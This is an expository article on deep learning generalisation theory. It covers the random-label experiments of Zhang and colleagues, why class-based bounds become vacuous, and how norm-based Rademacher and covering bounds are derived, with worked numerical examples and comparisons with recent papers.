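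The main test replaced every training image's label with a random class and changed nothing else. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. All four networks reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels. Guessing would score 10 per cent on the test set.

| Network | Weights | True labels, test accuracy | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, test accuracy |
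|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Inception V3 fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels on ImageNet without the researchers retuning its settings. Training on random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training on the true labels, according to *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (LawrenceC, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

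Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the images. They applied one fixed shuffle of the pixels to all images, then a different shuffle to each image, and finally replaced the pixels with Gaussian noise. The networks still fitted the training set. With noise or separately shuffled pixels, the networks began to converge sooner than with random labels on real images, perhaps because noise images lie further apart than photographs of similar objects. When the researchers randomised only a fraction of the labels, training error stayed at zero, while test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as that fraction grew.

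They also switched three kinds of regularisation on and off: weight decay, which penalises large weights; dropout, which disables random units during training; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. With true labels on CIFAR-10, Inception's test accuracy was 89.05 per cent with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75 per cent without either. On ImageNet it fell further, from 77.84 per cent with all three to 59.80 per cent with none, though augmentation alone gave 72.95 per cent.

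Regularisation did little to prevent the networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay at its usual strength, Inception and the larger perceptron still reached 100 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the smaller perceptron reached 99.21 per cent, but AlexNet failed to converge. With weight decay and dropout, Inception V3 fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the generalisation gap. The ImageNet figures support this only loosely, because removing regularisation widened the gap on true labels from 14 to 40 percentage points. The network still did far better on test images than guessing, which scores 0.1 per cent.

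### From a random fit to a vacuous bound

A randomly labelled data set is a sample from a probability distribution in which the label is independent of the image. On that distribution, Inception had a training error of zero and a test error of 90 per cent. A bound on the gap between training and test error that holds for every distribution must therefore allow a gap of about 0.9 on random labels. If the bound depends only on the architecture, the training method, the inputs and n, it must also allow a gap of about 0.9 on the true labels, because none of these changes with the labels.

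This argument covers the Rademacher complexity of the whole architecture and the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. It also covers uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how much the loss can change when one training example changes. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the paper, had proved stability bounds for SGD a year earlier.

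We can also calculate the Rademacher complexity. Its definition uses random signs, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Zhang and colleagues call the reduction to two classes straightforward, and one way to do it is to split the ten classes into two groups of five, labelled +1 and −1. A random class then becomes a fair random sign, and a network that predicts the class also predicts the sign. Inception therefore matched all 50,000 random signs.

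The complexity is an average over all draws of the signs, while the experiment used only one draw. But changing one sign moves the best correlation by at most 2/n, so McDiarmid's inequality keeps a single draw close to the average. For n = 50,000, a perfect fit on one draw implies with 95 per cent confidence that the complexity is at least 0.989. The standard bound for a network with zero training error is then at least 0.989 plus a confidence term of 0.018, which exceeds 1. Inception's actual error on the true labels was 0.14, and merging the classes into two groups could not raise it.

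The desymmetrisation inequality implies that the expected largest difference between training and test error in this class is at least about 0.25. The bound is therefore tight for the class, but it is very loose for the learned predictor.

One reply is that the architecture's full class is the wrong one to study, because SGD may reach only a small part of it. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) calls the size of that part the effective capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why the experiments undermine this reply. If the reachable class were simple, training and test error would be close on random labels too. Test error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would also be high, but in the experiments it was close to zero.

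The speed of training matters for the same reason. When a reader commenting on LawrenceC's post asked what results would have supported VC theory, one answer was that networks might have failed to fit random labels, or needed perhaps 100 times as many steps. A hundredfold slowdown would have left room for a bound on the networks that SGD can reach in an ordinary training run, but the actual slowdown was at most a factor of 3.5, which leaves very little room.

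However, the argument applies to the class of all networks that SGD can reach, whatever the labels. A smaller class could contain only the networks that SGD typically returns when it trains on correctly labelled photographs. Networks trained on random labels need not belong to this smaller class, so the experiments do not measure its complexity. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) blurs this distinction by remarking that hypotheses which fit random labels belong to classes with a Rademacher complexity of 1. That is true, but each of these hypotheses also belongs to smaller classes with a lower complexity.

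### A small network that can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting arbitrary labels takes few weights. For any n distinct points in d dimensions and any n target values, some two-layer network with 2n + d weights fits the targets exactly. Its units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^n w_j \max(\langle a, x\rangle - b_j,\, 0).$$

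All n hidden units share the direction a, which accounts for d weights, and each has its own threshold bⱼ and outgoing weight wⱼ.

To prove the theorem, we choose a so that the n points have different projections onto it. We number the points in order of their projections t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ and place the thresholds so that b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ < … < bₙ < tₙ. The first point then activates only the first unit, the second point activates only the first two, and so on. We can therefore set w₁ to fit the first target, then set w₂ to fit the second without changing the output on the first point, and continue through wₙ. This works because the n equations for w form a triangular system with positive diagonal entries, which always has a solution.

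The researchers cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so d is 2,352 and the construction needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network they trained. The construction has one hidden layer of 50,000 units, but a variant with k layers has a width of order n/k and still uses on the order of n + d weights in total.

The theorem applies to every labelling, but some labellings require larger weights than others. Suppose three points have projections 1, 2 and 3, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If every target is +1, the outgoing weights are 2, −4 and 4, with norm 6. If the targets alternate between +1, −1 and +1, the weights are 2, −8 and 16, with norm 18. A bound based on the number of weights is the same in both cases, but a bound based on their size might differ.

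### The norm comparison on MNIST

Zhang and colleagues examined weight norms in a linear model. If there are at least as many features as examples, the equations Xw = y usually have infinitely many solutions, all of which fit the training data exactly. Starting from w = 0, SGD only adds multiples of the training inputs to w, so any solution it converges to is a linear combination of those inputs. Only one solution has this form, and it has the smallest norm. With a kernel, one can find it by solving an n × n linear system, where n is the number of examples.

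They solved this system for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. With a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels, the test error was 1.2 per cent. Preprocessing the images with a Gabor wavelet transform, which picks out edges and textures, lowered it to 0.6 per cent. Adding regularisation improved neither result. Although the transform halved the error, it raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390, so they concluded that the minimum norm is "not predictive of generalization performance."

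Norms in different feature spaces are hard to compare. Doubling every feature halves the norm of w needed to make the same predictions, which is why the bound for linear classifiers contains the product of the norm B and the input radius R. A difference in scale may not explain the MNIST result, though. Every input has length 1 in a Gaussian kernel's feature space, so if the wavelet run used the same kernel as the pixel run, R was 1 in both and the bound was 77 per cent higher for the wavelets. If we treat each norm as that of a single two-class predictor with outputs ±1, the Rademacher term 2B/√n is about 1.8 for the pixels and 3.2 for the wavelets. Both bounds hold, but they are vacuous and rank the two models in the wrong order.

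We can conclude less from the comparison about predictors that share the same features. Zhang and colleagues note that one can construct a bad interpolator by fitting the training data together with randomly labeled test data, and that its norm is much larger than the minimum. The norm therefore does separate this bad solution from the good, minimum-norm one within a single feature space, but in their experiment it failed as a guide to which features to use.

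### Bounds that use the trained weights

After the random-label experiments, theorists looked for weight norms that SGD keeps small when it trains on real data, according to a Locus Lab (2019) post on Nagarajan and Kolter's work. They hoped to apply uniform convergence to the smaller class of networks with small norms. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) state in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that limiting such a norm must guarantee generalisation, and that networks trained on real labels must have much lower values of it than networks trained on random ones.

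The researchers compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random labels, using a VGG architecture and subsets of CIFAR-10. They divided each norm by the margin, which they defined as the value that 5 per cent of the training points fall below. Training keeps enlarging the weights after the network has fitted every example, so the final norm depends mostly on when training stops, and comparing norms without dividing by the margin means little. The networks trained on random labels had higher values on all four norm-based measures they tried. The difference grew with the number of training examples, n, as one would expect if every additional random label requires new capacity.

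Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, found a similar separation between true and random labels with AlexNet. The raw margins looked much the same for both, but once divided by a complexity measure built from the norms of the layers, the margins for the true labels were clearly larger. Bartlett et al. describe any analysis that only counts the possible labellings as "doomed", since networks can produce all of them. Their own bound depends on the trained weights and margins.

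A useful bound must be smaller for a network trained on true labels than for one trained on random labels, but a bound that passes this test need not be tight. A network with zero training error on random labels has a test error of 0.9, so any valid bound for it must typically be at least 0.9. A bound well below 0.9 for the network trained on true labels therefore separates the two. A bound of 1,000 for true labels and 10,000 for random labels also separates them, but it is vacuous for both.

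*Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022) reversed the separation by training wide five-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images, with target outputs ten times larger for the random labels than for the true ones. The network trained on random labels then had the larger normalised margins, although its test accuracy was 8.3 per cent, against 88 per cent for the other network. The order that Bartlett and colleagues observed therefore depends on how the networks are trained. This result is consistent with their theorem, because their bound must be vacuous for the random-label network and so also for the true-label network, whose margins were smaller.

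Limiting a network's slope does not prevent it from fitting random labels either. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) describes a 1-Lipschitz network, meaning one whose output can change by no more than its input does, that still fitted random labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Dividing any network's output by a large enough constant meets such a limit without changing its classifications, so the limit restricts a classifier only if a margin is also required.

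### Did the paper end classical theory?

LawrenceC writes, admitting to some exaggeration, that the 2016 paper "arguably killed classical deep learning theory", meaning the attempt to explain trained networks with generalisation bounds from statistical learning theory. LawrenceC also promised a sequel about a second paper, Nagarajan and Kolter's of 2019, that completed the refutation. The claim about the 2016 paper is correct when stated carefully. The paper's experiments rule out complexity measures that depend only on the class of networks and on data-independent properties of the training algorithm.

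A network can have small weights without any penalty on their size, so explanations based on weight norms don't depend on explicit regularisation. In the linear model of the same 2016 paper, SGD finds the solution with the smallest norm without a penalty. LawrenceC's post is therefore wrong to include these explanations when it argues that, since networks generalise without explicit regularisation, "any generalization bound that depends on regularization" fails to explain them. The runs with weight decay don't rule out these explanations either, because a fixed penalty doesn't fix the norm. A network's weights can grow to fit random labels despite the larger penalty, and a bound based on the final norm would then be larger.

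A reader objected under the post that nonuniform learning and PAC-Bayes were both in a standard 2014 textbook and "sidestep the killer results". Nonuniform learning gives each class in a sequence its own bound, as in the earlier construction with balls of growing radius. A network trained on real labels might fall into a class with a bound of 0.3, and one trained on random labels into a class with a bound above 0.9. Both bounds can hold even though the union of the classes has complexity 1. PAC-Bayes bounds can also differ between the two networks because they depend on the weights that training produces.

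The reply is right about the logic, but it doesn't supply a measure that gives a useful number. The reader concedes that the right measure had yet to be found and that weight norm was evidently not it. Zhang and colleagues had made much the same point in 2016, writing that "we have yet to discover a precise formal measure" under which these networks are simple.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a further objection to nonuniform learning. Its usual algorithm, structural risk minimisation, accepts some training error in exchange for a simpler class, but an interpolator fits the training data exactly. If label noise makes even the best possible classifier err with probability q, an interpolator has a gap of at least q however large n is. They conclude that bounds on the gap must be vacuous here.

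That conclusion is too strong if "vacuous" means a bound of 1 or more. With q = 0.1, a bound of 0.15 on an interpolator's test error would be informative and nearly tight. Noise does rule out a bound that shrinks to zero as n grows, so interpolators of noisy data can't stay inside one fixed simple class. A nonuniform bound holds for every network in the sequence at once, so the algorithm doesn't have to minimise it. In a footnote, Sterkenburg and colleagues report Mikhail Belkin's remark that the 2016 findings do not yet exclude data-dependent bounds such as margin bounds.

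A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, LawrenceC took a kinder view of other parts of the field, especially work on very wide networks, but still called the 2016 and 2019 papers "genuinely damning" for PAC-Bayes and uniform convergence. The random-label experiments can't support that verdict for PAC-Bayes, or for uniform convergence over classes that depend on a norm or margin. For those methods, the evidence has to come from the 2019 paper and from how the bounds perform when computed for trained networks.

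## How are norm-based bounds for deep networks derived, and where do they become loose?

The bounds that survive the random-label experiments depend on the size of the trained weights. For a linear classifier, that size is the length of one vector. A deep network has a matrix of weights for every layer, and there are several ways to measure a matrix. The networks in this section have the form

$$f(x) = W_D\,\phi(W_{D-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x))),$$

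where D is the depth, φ applies the ReLU to each entry, and the output f(x) is a single score. Three bounds from 2015 to 2018 form the historical core of the theory, and most later ones modify them.

### Three norms for a weight matrix

The spectral norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The (2,1) norm $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of W's rows, where each row holds the incoming weights of one unit.

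Two layers, each with 100 inputs and 100 units, can have the same spectral norm but different Frobenius and (2,1) norms. A "thin" layer has a single non-zero weight, equal to 2, so all three norms are 2. A "rotation" layer rotates every vector and doubles its length. Its spectral norm is also 2, but each of its 100 rows has length 2, so its Frobenius norm is 20 and its (2,1) norm is 200.

The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, which is never larger than the (2,1) norm. For a layer with m inputs and m units, each norm in this order is at most √m times the previous one. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so the two are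 equal only for matrices of rank one.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) bounds the Rademacher complexity of a deep network by reducing it to that of a network with one fewer layer, a method known as peeling. The theorem covers a family of norms. In the simplest case, layer j has Frobenius norm at most $M_j$ and every input has length at most R.

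As with a linear classifier, the last-layer weights that maximize the Rademacher sum point along v = Σσᵢφ(g(xᵢ)), the signed sum of the layer's inputs, where g(x) is the last hidden layer's output before the ReLU. The maximum is $M_D\|v\|$, so removing the last layer contributes a factor of $M_D$.

Each entry of v belongs to one hidden unit. Doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its entry, because φ(2z) = 2φ(z). These incoming weights form a row of the weight matrix, and the Frobenius norm limits the total squared length of the rows. Under this limit, ‖v‖ is largest when only one unit has nonzero incoming weights, however wide the network is. This step contributes a factor of $M_{D-1}$ and leaves the largest absolute value of Σσᵢφ(⟨u, h(xᵢ)⟩) over all vectors u of length at most 1, where h(x) is the output of the layer below.

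The absolute value produces the factor of 2. It is at most the sum of a positive and a negative part, and both parts have the same mean because the signs are symmetric. The contraction lemma then removes φ, which leaves the length of Σσᵢh(xᵢ), the same kind of quantity as v but one layer lower. Repeating the step down to the inputs gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S \le \frac{2^{D-1}\,R\,\prod_{j=1}^D M_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

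The width does not appear in the bound. With one layer, the bound is the same as the one for linear classifiers, but the factor $2^{D-1}$ is 512 with ten layers and about $6\times10^{29}$ with a hundred.

### Peeling inside a logarithm

In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018) used networks with one unit per layer to argue that this growth does not always reflect the true complexity. Such a network computes the same function as a single ReLU unit whose weight vector has norm equal to the product of the layers' norms. Its complexity is therefore of order $R\prod M_j/\sqrt n$ at any depth.

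The factor of 2 in an individual peeling step is generally unavoidable, so Golowich and colleagues changed the quantity from which they peel. Jensen's inequality gives, for any random Z and any positive λ,

$$\mathbb{E}\,Z \le \frac1\lambda\ln \mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda Z}.$$

They take Z to be the largest correlation with the signs and peel the layers inside the exponential. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but the factors now accumulate under the logarithm. Writing M for the product of the $M_j$, the result is

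$$n\,\mathrm{Rad}_S \le \frac{D\ln 2}{\lambda} + \frac1\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\exp\Big(\lambda M\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\Big).$$

The length of Σσᵢxᵢ rarely strays far above its mean, which is at most R√n, so the second term is at most MR√n + λM²R²n/2. The best λ balances the two terms that depend on it and gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S \le \frac{\big(1+\sqrt{2D\ln 2}\big)\,R\,\prod_{j=1}^D M_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

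For ten layers the depth factor falls from 512 to 4.7, and for a hundred layers it is about 13. A function that grows faster than the exponential would have a mean over the random signs that is hard to bound, though it might seem to weaken the dependence on depth further.

Telgarsky gives a variant, suggested by Ziwei Ji, in which the depth factor multiplies the spectral norm of the data matrix instead of its Frobenius norm. Its constant is eight times larger, so it improves the bound only when the inputs spread over at least 65 directions.

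Golowich and colleagues also found a bound with no explicit dependence on depth. Suppose a network has 100 layers and the product of its Frobenius norms is only ten times the product of its spectral norms. Then the ratio of the two norms is at most $10^{1/100}$, or 1.023, in at least one layer, so that layer is close to rank one. Replacing it with a rank-one matrix hardly changes the network's output. A rank-one layer passes on a single number, so everything above it is a function of one variable, which adds little complexity. Optimizing how far down to look for such a layer gives a bound that falls as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. At n = 60,000, even ignoring its extra logarithmic factors, this bound is smaller than the √D bound only for networks deeper than about 245 layers. Golowich and colleagues call the condition on the norms "quite restrictive in practice", because if every layer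 has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, the product of those norms is at least $2^D$.

### Covering the class with a finite list

The 2017 bound of Bartlett and colleagues largely replaces Frobenius norms with spectral norms. Its proof builds a finite list of networks such that every network in the class gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some network on the list. The logarithm of the list's length, known as the metric entropy, then bounds the Rademacher complexity through a refinement of Massart's lemma that combines lists of different accuracy.

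The proof uses a sampling argument due to Bernard Maurey to list the possible outputs of one layer. A weight matrix is a weighted sum of matrices with a single non-zero entry. After suitable rescaling, one can approximate it by averaging k of these matrices, drawn at random in proportion to their weights, with a squared error that falls as 1/k. If the layer's (2,1) norm is at most b and its inputs form a matrix X, an accuracy of ε requires about $b^2\|X\|_F^2/\epsilon^2$ draws. There are at most 2m² matrices to draw from, so the logarithm of the number of possible averages is about k ln(2m²).

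Later layers magnify an error by their spectral norms, so the lists for early layers must be correspondingly finer. Let $s_j$ be the spectral norm of layer j, $b_j$ its (2,1) norm and $\alpha_j$ its share of the total permitted error. The layer then adds an amount proportional to $(b_j/s_j)^2/\alpha_j^2$ to the entropy. The shares that minimise the total are proportional to $(b_j/s_j)^{2/3}$, which explains the unusual exponents in the final bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ satisfy

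$$L(f) \le \hat L_\gamma(f) + \tilde O\left(\frac{R\prod_j\|W_j\|}{\gamma\sqrt n}\left[\sum_{j=1}^D\left(\frac{\|W_j^\top-A_j^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_j\|}\right)^{2/3}\right]^{3/2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where the symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms.

The factors R/√n and 1/γ also appear in bounds for linear classifiers. The product of spectral norms limits the slope of the network. Moving an input by a distance t changes the score by at most t times this product, because the ReLU never increases distances.

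The bracket measures how many different functions the layers can represent at that slope. If the matrices $A_j$ are zero, it lies between $D^{3/2}$ and $D^{3/2}m$. The reference matrices $A_j$ can also take other values, as long as they do not depend on the data. If they are the initial weights, the bracket depends on each layer's distance from initialisation, so a layer that training leaves unchanged adds nothing. For residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their own input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix.

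Limiting the slope alone would not give a useful bound. Golowich and colleagues note that treating a network as an arbitrary function of limited slope gives a complexity that falls only as $n^{-1/d}$ for n training examples with d-dimensional inputs. For MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training examples, this factor is 0.986.

### A ten-layer example

Suppose a ten-layer network has a spectral norm of 2 in every layer, the inputs have length 1, and n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set. The product of the spectral norms is $2^{10}$ = 1,024. Dividing by √n, about 245, gives a leading term of about 4.2 for the 2017 bound, before dividing by the margin.

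The other factors depend on the type of layer. The table compares a network of ten thin layers with one that has nine rotation layers followed by an output row of length 2. In both cases, the margin is 1 and the reference matrices are zero. The last row leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Factor multiplying R/(γ√n) | Thin network | Rotation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues (2015) | $2^{D-1}\prod\lVert W_j\rVert_F$ | 2,140 | $2.1\times10^{12}$ |
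| Golowich and colleagues (2018) | $(1+\sqrt{2D\ln2})\prod\lVert W_j\rVert_F$ | 20 | $2.0\times10^{10}$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues (2017) | $\prod\lVert W_j\rVert$ times the bracket | 132 | 11,400 |

The peeling bound is smaller for the thin network, where the norms coincide, but the covering bound is far smaller for the rotation network. Neyshabur and others used PAC-Bayes methods to prove a similar bound, which is never better than the covering bound, ignoring logarithmic factors.

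A larger margin reduces all these values. But since the inputs have length 1, neither scores nor margins can exceed 1,024 in either network. For the thin network at this maximum margin, the 2017 term without constants is 0.13. The explicit version of the theorem multiplies this by 72 ln(2m) ln n, which is about 4,200 at width 100, giving a value above 500. It would take more than 90 billion examples to bring this below 1.

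### Why the product of norms remains

Multiplying the first layer of a ReLU network by ten multiplies all scores and margins by ten without changing any predictions. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out that a margin bound without the norms would therefore be invalid, because rescaling the weights could make it arbitrarily small. The bound must include a quantity that grows with the weights as fast as the margin does.

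A lower bound shows that, for the Frobenius class, this must be the product. Give each layer one active unit, and let every layer use its full norm $M_j$. The network then computes ±Mφ(⟨u, x⟩), where M is the product, u is any unit vector, and the last layer determines the sign. Since φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, the correlations of φ(⟨u, x⟩) and φ(−⟨u, x⟩) with the random signs differ by exactly Σσᵢ⟨u, xᵢ⟩. At least one of the two correlations is at least half as large as this difference, in absolute value. If u points along Σσᵢxᵢ and all inputs have length R, the Khintchine–Kahane inequality gives

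$$\mathrm{Rad}_S \ge \frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{R\prod_{j=1}^D M_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

For ten layers, the lower bound has a factor of 0.35 and the 2018 upper bound has a factor of 4.7. A better proof could therefore reduce the 2018 estimate by at most a factor of about 13. For general depth D, the gap is of order √D, so the 2018 bound is tight for the class up to a factor of that order.

Such a bound can still be loose for the learned predictor, as the Frobenius class of the rotation network shows. Nine of the network's layers have a Frobenius norm of 20, so the class includes thin networks with a slope of $20^9\times2$, or about $10^{12}$, while the rotation network's slope is at most 1,024. A uniform bound for this class has to cover the steep thin networks even if training always returns networks like the rotation network. The complexity of the class at n = 60,000 is at least 1.5 billion,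 so a smaller bound requires a smaller class.

Spectral norms define a more suitable class for this network, but the upper and lower bounds for that class are further apart. Bartlett and colleagues wrote a linear function as a deep ReLU network to prove a lower bound that contains the product of spectral norms but not the bracketed factor. For the rotation network's norm limits, this type of argument gives a lower bound of about 1.5, while the upper estimate is 11,400 times constants and logarithms.

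Golowich and colleagues showed that bounding only the spectral norms of the layers cannot, in general, remove the dependence on width. A single layer with m outputs shows why. Let the inputs have norm R and point in m perpendicular directions, with n/m examples in each, and let the loss on an example in direction k depend only on output k. A diagonal matrix with entries ±s has spectral norm s for every choice of signs, so it can match the majority random sign in each of the m groups separately. The complexity is then about $0.8\,sR\sqrt{m/n}$, which grows with the width m. For deeper networks, their construction uses an activation function that combines several units, so it does not show that the dependence on width is unavoidable for ordinary ReLU networks.

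*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) removes the dependence on width by limiting the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others, but this requires a very large sample. For the linear class behind this result, an accuracy of ε requires about $2^{B^2/\epsilon^2}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where B limits the Frobenius norm. The paper proves a lower bound of the same form. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100.

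Upper and lower bounds are closer if one limits the sum of absolute weights entering each unit. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, give upper and lower bounds for ReLU networks that both contain the product of the largest such sum in each layer. When the typical size of some input coordinate is close to the maximum allowed, the two bounds differ only by a factor of order $\sqrt{D+\ln d}$, where d is the number of input coordinates. For smooth activation functions, their lower bound falls as 1/n and no longer matches the upper bound.

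Limiting the sum of squared weights over all layers, which weight decay penalises, still allows a large product of norms. If the sum is Q and the network has D layers, the product of Frobenius norms can reach $(Q/D)^{D/2}$. For ten layers, this is 1,024 when Q = 40 and about a million when Q = 160. Neyshabur and colleagues constructed networks that realise every labelling of a set of points with a fixed margin, and concluded that the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with depth under such a limit.

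The proofs also assume the worst case for how layers interact. The product of spectral norms equals the network's actual slope only if each layer's output lies in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Telgarsky notes that the peeling proofs do not "coordinate" adjacent layers. The norm of the matrix product $W_D\cdots W_1$ cannot replace the product of norms, because it can be zero even when the network's output is not. For example, if the first layer maps a number x to (x, −x) and the second adds its two inputs, the matrix product is 0, but with a ReLU in between the network computes |x|.

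### Convolutions, low rank and sparse activity

Later bounds reduce these factors for networks with additional structure. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, describe a 2023 bound by Galanti and colleagues that uses this sparsity. In the present notation it has the form

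$$\frac{R_{\mathrm{patch}}\,\sqrt D\,\prod_{j=1}^D p_j\|W_j\|_F}{\sqrt n},$$

where $R_{\mathrm{patch}}$ is the largest norm of any patch and $p_j$ is the spatial dimension of the patches at layer j. Replacing the norm of a whole image with that of a patch helps, but the product of the $p_j$ still grows exponentially with depth unless the patches have dimension one. With $p_j$ = 2 in ten layers, it adds another factor of 1,024.

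The bound of Ledent and colleagues itself applies to networks whose weight matrices are approximately low in rank. It uses the Schatten quasi-norm, the sum $\sum_k s_k(W)^p$ over the singular values of a matrix. As p approaches zero, this sum approaches the rank. For a network of width m and zero reference matrices, with the same p in every layer and the margin treated as a constant, the bound is

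$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac Dn}\left[\sum_{j=1}^D\Big(R\prod_i\|W_i\|\Big)^{\frac{2p}{p+2}}\left(\frac{\sum_k s_k(W_j)^p}{\|W_j\|^p}\right)^{\frac{2}{p+2}}(2m)^{1+\frac{p}{p+2}}\right]^{1/2}\right).$$

After we take the square root, the product of spectral norms appears to the power p/(p + 2). At p = 1, the 1,024 in the ten-layer example becomes about 10. At p = 0, the product disappears and the bound is roughly $\sqrt{2D^2rm/n}$ for layers of rank r, which is similar to counting the weights. Without constants and logarithms, this is about 5.5 for the rotation network and would be about 0.8 if its layers had rank 2. Counting weights therefore gives a far smaller number for the full-rank rotation network than any norm-based bound in the table.

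Weight decay gives some reason to expect trained layers to have low rank. If a network with D layers has no activation functions, its layers multiply to a single matrix A, and the smallest total of squared weights that produces A is $D\sum_k s_k(A)^{2/D}$, where $s_k(A)$ are the singular values of A. With ten layers, a singular value of 0.01 adds 40 per cent as much to this total as a singular value of 1, so weight decay favours matrices with few non-zero singular values. Ledent and colleagues cite work showing a similar effect in networks with activation functions under specific conditions. They also discuss another low-rank bound with a factor of $C^D$, where C is at least 11, so this factor alone is more than 25 billion for ten layers.

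Another kind of sparsity concerns which units are active. In a ReLU network, a given input may activate only a few hidden units, even if different inputs together use all of them. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of m units, of which at most k are active on any allowed input. Let w be the largest outgoing weight times the length of the longest incoming weight vector, and β the largest outgoing weight times the largest threshold. Their September 2026 paper proves

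$$\mathrm{Rad}_S \le C\,wR\,\min\left\{k,\ \sqrt{\frac{mk}{n}}\,\ln^{3/2}(2n)\right\} + \frac{k\beta}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof counts pairs of an example and a unit active on it. Each of the n examples activates at most k units, so there are at most kn pairs. A unit active on t examples can contribute only about √t to the sum with random signs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the m units together contribute at most about $\sqrt{mkn}$, and dividing by n gives the rate. For the lower bound, the proof divides the units into m/k groups of k, and each group responds to its own input direction. If the input space has enough dimensions, this gives the same expression without the logarithm and with a constant of $1/(4\sqrt2)$.

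The condition must hold for every allowed input, so the result depends on which inputs are allowed. Without thresholds, every non-zero unit is active at either a typical point x or its opposite −x. If both points are allowed, at most k units are active at each, so the network has at most 2k non-zero units and its complexity is only of order $kwR/\sqrt n$. With large enough thresholds, the higher rate is possible even when the condition holds on the entire ball of radius R.

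At ordinary sample sizes, the near-match is more useful for the rate than for the bound's numerical value. For m = 1,000, k = 10, n = 60,000 and wR = 1, with no thresholds, the rate $\sqrt{mk/n}$ is 0.41, a tenth of the 4.1 that $m/\sqrt n$ gives without sparsity. But the logarithmic factor is about 40, and the constant C that Li and colleagues derive is about 434, so the sparse term in the bound is about 7,100. Their simpler bound of $2m/\sqrt n$, which ignores sparsity, gives 8.2 for the same network.

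## Do norm-based bounds track the test error of trained networks?

A vacuous bound may still help explain why a network generalises. Few of the constants in these proofs are the best possible, and theorists often answer complaints about a bound's size by saying that it is meant to identify which properties of a network matter. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) calls this "a standard retort". If the theorists are right, a bound of 10,000 should still fall when the test error falls.

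Researchers have tested whether norm-based bounds track test error by training one kind of network on increasing amounts of data, and by training thousands of different networks and checking whether the bound ranks them in the same order as their test error. The results distinguish three ways a bound can fail. It can be too large, it can move in the wrong direction as the sample size n or the width grows, or it can rank worse networks ahead of better ones. Dividing by 1,000 turns a bound that is always 1,000 times too large into a good predictor, but no constant factor can correct a bound that rises while the error falls.

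### More data and larger bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1, and stopped training when the network classified 99 per cent of its training examples with a margin of at least 10. This rule fixes the margin γ in the bounds at 10, so the bounds vary only with the weights and the training set size n.

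The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$. The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew about as fast as $n$. Nagarajan and Kolter computed the 2017 covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues and the similar PAC-Bayes bound, leaving out logarithms. Both grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the test error by 63 per cent and makes the bounds almost five times larger.

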